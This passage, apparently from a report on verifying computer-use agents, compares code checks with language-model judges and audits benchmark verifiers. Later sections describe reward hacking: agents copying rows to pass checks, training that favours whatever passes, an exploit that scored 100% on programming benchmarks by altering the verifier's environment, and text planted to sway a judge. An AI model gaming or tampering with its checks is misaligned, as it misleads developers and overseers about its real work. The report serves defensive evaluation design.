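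Many of those 300 items concerned websites that had changed their layout or blocked automated visitors, and others concerned applications that loaded too slowly for the setup script, so the total isn't a count of wrong verdicts. Where a task had a real problem, the lab mostly changed the verifier rather than the instruction, to keep old and new scores roughly comparable.

One repaired task, which closely resembles the sales example, asks the agent to join two CSV files but doesn't mention the header rows, so the verifier now gives full marks for any valid way of joining them. Another asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The empty line between the paragraphs may have either spacing, but the stored solution allowed only one. The authors had also marked a request to customise the background in a code editor as impossible because they hadn't thought of installing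 an extension.

Even careful authors miss such alternatives because they write the verifier with one solution in mind, and agents then try many others. Testing the verifier before use catches the alternatives that someone thought to construct, but the rest appear only after agents attempt the task.

### Code checks against a judge that reads screenshots

Wei and colleagues compared their code checks with a language-model judge on 120 finished attempts that people had also assessed. Both methods used the same checklist. The judge first read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps that mattered for each condition. It then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more screenshots.

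| Method | Tasks on which it matched people | Checklist items on which it matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
| Judge | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because one wrong item can reverse the verdict. The judge's mistakes often involved small on-screen details. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection, and the screenshot would look almost right. Terminal work was harder still to judge because the decisive line might have scrolled out of view. Unlike Advani's judges, which had only text, this judge at least had screenshots of the workspace.

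But the comparison favours code in several ways. Wei and colleagues had repaired their code checks before the final count. To find errors, they had a strong agent attempt 450 simple tasks, saved the final states, and compared the code's result for each condition with a language model's judgement. The two disagreed on at least one condition in 159 tasks, and the researchers attributed 76 of these disagreements to errors in the code checks.

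The repair procedure could change the checks and their documentation, but not the task, the frozen state or the expected result. It fixed 68 of the 76 cases within three rounds, 47 of them in the first. Agreement with people on the 120-task set rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

If 85.2% refers to whole tasks, the unrepaired checks agreed with people on about 102 of the 120 tasks. Their lead over the judge would then have been about 7 tasks instead of 18. The judge had no comparable round of repairs.

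The choice of tasks also helped the verifier. The system kept a proposed task only if code could read the result or the researchers could extend the verifier to read it. The researchers also set aside the 17 tasks with conditions that needed a visual judgement. A benchmark of such tasks might well have favoured the judge.

The repairs relied on a language model to find errors, so they would miss any mistake that the model and the code both made. A judge that is often wrong can still help find errors, because each disagreement with the code only marks a case for closer inspection. The final comparison with people is better evidence, and it supports using code checks for tasks with readable results, after someone has debugged the checks on real attempts.

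### Where a judge has the advantage

If an agent orders shoes from a live shop, the harness can't query the shop's database. If an agent designs a poster, code can read the font size but can't easily check whether the poster looks crowded. In such cases, a judge may be the only practical verifier, so it matters how accurate a carefully built one can be.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which checks web tasks. It writes a rubric from the instruction alone, so that it doesn't fit the criteria to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, whereas earlier verifiers tended to read either too many screenshots at once or only the last few. A separate pass looks for side effects the user didn't request, such as a warranty added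 to the shopping cart.

The verifier gives two scores. The process score is the share of rubric points that the agent earned, leaving out criteria that turned out not to apply. It is useful for diagnosing the agent. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it, because it has no password for the site's login page, can get full process credit and an outcome score of 0.

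Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome scores with human labels on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their own staff labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled 106. In the table, FA is the false-acceptance rate and FR the false-rejection rate.

| Judge and model | FA, 140 attempts | FR, 140 attempts | FA, 106 attempts | FR, 106 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
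| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier has a much lower false-acceptance rate than the older judges, even when those judges use the same model. But it rejected nearly a third of the real successes in both sets. The developers used the 140 attempts to tune it, so 8% is a fairer estimate of its false-acceptance rate than 1%.

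When most attempts fail, even an 8% false positive rate can make a large share of a verifier's passes wrong. The published figures imply that people considered only about 16 of the 106 attempts successful, and that the verifier passed about 18, of which roughly 7, or about four in ten, were failures. On the other set, where more than half the attempts had succeeded, nearly all the verifier's passes were right.

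The verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Cohen's κ measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the 106 attempts, κ was 0.58 between the verifier and the human labels and between 0.53 and 0.57 among the annotators. These values reflect the difficulty of labeling the attempts as much as the quality of the verifier.

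After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their own outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some had evidently missed a mistake, though others may have deferred to the verifier's confident explanation. Rosset and colleagues also checked 30 attempts that experts on another project had labelled as successes, and rejected 8 of them under their own guidelines. A verifier's error rate against human labels therefore depends partly on how strict the labellers were.

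The choice of judge can change a benchmark result considerably. On the WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave an agent based on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 71.0%. The true rate is probably in between, since the first judge accepts many failures and the second rejects many successes.

### A judge that reads the saved state

A judge can also open files and query databases. The one in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts after the agent has stopped. It checks which applications, folders and databases the machine has, then writes a list of requirements. For each requirement, it chooses what to inspect, such as a screenshot, a file or a database record. Its tools can only read, so it can't alter the state it is judging.

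VeriCUA also limits what each piece of evidence can prove. The agent's closing message can suggest where to look but can't by itself establish that a requirement is met. When the judge has access to the machine, it needs confirmation from something saved, such as a file. To establish that a requirement is not met, it needs two separate checks that agree. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge abstains.

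Sun and colleagues tested it on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). They compared it with a simple judge that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot, and with a script that a model wrote for each task. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' own verifiers supplied the reference verdicts.

| Benchmark | FA, simple judge | FA, generated script | FA, VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided attempts |
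|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

Abstentions count as failures here, which keeps false acceptances low but makes false rejections more common. VeriCUA missed 12% of the successes on AndroidWorld, 29% on OSWorld and 40% on ScienceBoard. Missing successes may be acceptable when selecting training examples, but it would make a published score too low.

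In one phone task, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three. The other two methods marked the attempt as successful, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media records.

In another test on AndroidWorld, VeriCUA recognised more successes when it could read saved files and application data as well as the screen. It reached a verdict on 82% of the attempts, compared with 45% using the screen alone, and recognised 87.9% of the successes, compared with 57.6%. Both versions falsely accepted 3 of 41 failures. VeriCUA took about 97 seconds per attempt, compared with about 60 for the generated script.

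The OSWorld figures also contain errors from the official verifier. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false acceptances to that verifier, which had rejected correct work. If they are right, VeriCUA's real false-acceptance rate on OSWorld was about 5% instead of 13.9%, and the official verifier was wrong on at least 18 of roughly 201 recorded failures, or 9%. It may have rejected other correct attempts that VeriCUA also failed to recognise, so the 9% is reasonably consistent with the 14% that Dong and colleagues found.

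### Too strict or too lenient

A model can also write a complete verifier before any agent has attempted the task. The verifier runs quickly and gives consistent results, but the model has no real attempts to test it on. *Veritas* gives the model three kinds of help. The first is a list of exactly which evidence the verifier will receive, with an instruction that the saved state overrides anything said in a conversation. The second is a library of 19,603 rules that supplies obligations from fields such as banking and law. The third is a set of nine short principles for writing checks that are neither too strict nor too lenient.

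One banking task shows why the first kind of help matters. The agent has to verify a customer's identity, and the database should record the verification. The researchers took a good attempt and removed the verification call. A verifier written without the extra help passed the altered attempt because the customer had mentioned a date of birth in the conversation. The *Veritas* verifier checked for the database record and rejected the attempt.

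The researchers measured agreement with official verdicts they had already checked, counting a missing verdict as wrong. With the same model, *Veritas* reached a κ of 0.79 on tau2-bench, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary coding agents. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the figures were 0.47 and 0.39. But GPT-5.6-Sol did better with OpenAI's own coding agent than with *Veritas* on all three benchmarks with reported results in which the verifier runs code.

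Most of the remaining errors were false rejections. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers from *Veritas* rejected 97% of the untouched workspaces and 89% of the damaged solutions, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Extra information could lead to more false rejections. On tau2-bench, when the model had the evidence list and the rule library without the nine principles, it wrote more checks, and more of them rejected correct work. κ fell to 0.25, compared with 0.56 for the same coding agent with no help.

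Official verifiers mostly had the opposite fault. The same researchers built correct and incorrect results for six benchmarks and ran the official verifiers on those results. The table covers five of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 146 | 33 accept a result that narrowly misses the goal, and 23 others give full marks for doing nothing |
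| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 give full marks to a solution with a piece removed |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 accept a wrong result or reject a correct one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a defective output |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 500 | the judge changes its verdict on an identical answer in 72 and rejects a correct paraphrase in 47 |

One verifier in Agents' Last Exam compared five totals from a data-processing job but didn't check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". A verifier for the sales report has the same flaw if it counts rows without comparing their contents.

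These figures count tasks with a weakness, so they don't show what share of real attempts benefited from one. The researchers chose wrong results that were likely to expose faults, and ordinary agents may rarely produce such results. Their finding is also consistent with the false rejections in Dong and colleagues' audit, which looked only at recorded failures and so could not detect verifiers that accept wrong results.

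### When agents learn what passes

A weakness in a verifier that ordinary attempts rarely expose becomes more serious when its verdicts are used to train an agent, because training makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely, whether or not the score was deserved.

Suppose 99% of an agent's attempts at tasks like the sales report are honest, and 30% of those succeed. In the other 1%, the agent repeats one row until the file has the expected number of rows. The five-check verifier always passes these attempts but makes no other mistakes. In each round of training, the developers discard the attempts that fail and train the agent so that its next attempts have the same proportions of honest and repeated-row attempts as those that passed.

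| After round | Share of attempts that copy one row | Recorded success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |

The recorded score more than doubles, while the true rate falls by more than half. Real training is less crude, and honest attempts would usually improve as well. But the agent doesn't need to know about the verifier or intend to cheat, because selection alone favours whatever passes.

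Even without training, a developer who builds several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best score will tend to choose one that benefits from false acceptances. People who build judges also have to guard against this. When Rosset and colleagues let an AI agent improve their verifier's prompts, they used a second agent to check that the first hadn't copied test examples into them.

False rejections withhold reward from correct attempts, which slows learning and can discourage unusual but valid methods. A developer might tolerate many of them to avoid rewarding wrong work.

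The simplest kind of lenient verifier passes an agent that does nothing. In the audit, 23 tau2-bench tasks allow this. All are airline tasks in which the agent should change nothing, for example because company policy forbids what the customer wants. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) already warned about agents that score without doing any work. The usual test of running the verifier on an untouched workspace detects this problem, but fixing it requires checking something else, such as what the agent told the customer.

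Wang and colleagues built *CUA-GYM* for training, so they tried to prevent false acceptances from the start. They hid the solution script from the reward writer and had several models rate each task, partly on how easily an agent could cheat the reward. Another model then attempted the task to check that it was solvable and that the reward matched real success.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks and measured its score on OSWorld-Verified, which uses different tasks and verifiers. If the model had mainly learned to exploit the rewards, its training reward should have risen while its OSWorld-Verified score stalled. They didn't see this in any of the three runs. That is encouraging, but the model could still have cheated a little while also improving. They acknowledge that their precautions reduce this kind of cheating but don't eliminate it,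 since a check may be too loose or may measure something that usually, but not always, accompanies success.

### Keeping the verifier out of the agent's reach

Better checks don't help if the agent can change the verifier. The formula V(s0, sH, y) applies only if V is fixed before the run and stays fixed. If some action in A can alter the verifier's program, the software it runs on or the score it records, a score of 1 no longer implies anything about the report, because the agent can influence how its work is marked.

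*Veritas* cites other researchers' finding that an exploit that solved no tasks scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, three well-known programming and command-line benchmarks. The official verifiers ran their tests inside an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and they relied on the output, so the exploit would have worked even if the tests were perfect.

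A harness can avoid this by copying the final state to a separate machine once the agent and all its background processes have stopped. The verifier should run there with its own software, because a program that the agent left behind may not do what its name suggests. It should also use a copy of s0 that the agent can't edit, since the expected rows come from s0. VeriCUA's phone tests do part of this by saving a snapshot after the attempt and giving the judge read-only access to it.

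Sometimes the verifier has to run in the agent's environment because it needs a live application. Wei and colleagues run their checks inside the sandbox for this reason, and their harness uploads the verifier there before the agent starts. The agent's account should then be unable to change or read the verifier's files. Read access matters because an agent that knows the exact checks can satisfy them without doing the rest of the work.

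A language-model judge is harder to isolate because it has to read what the agent wrote. A file or closing message might contain assurances or even instructions aimed at the judge. The harness can instruct the judge to treat such text as part of the work under review, and can require evidence from the saved state before a requirement counts as met. Neither measure is as reliable as using code that the agent can't change to compare the report's rows with the original sales files.
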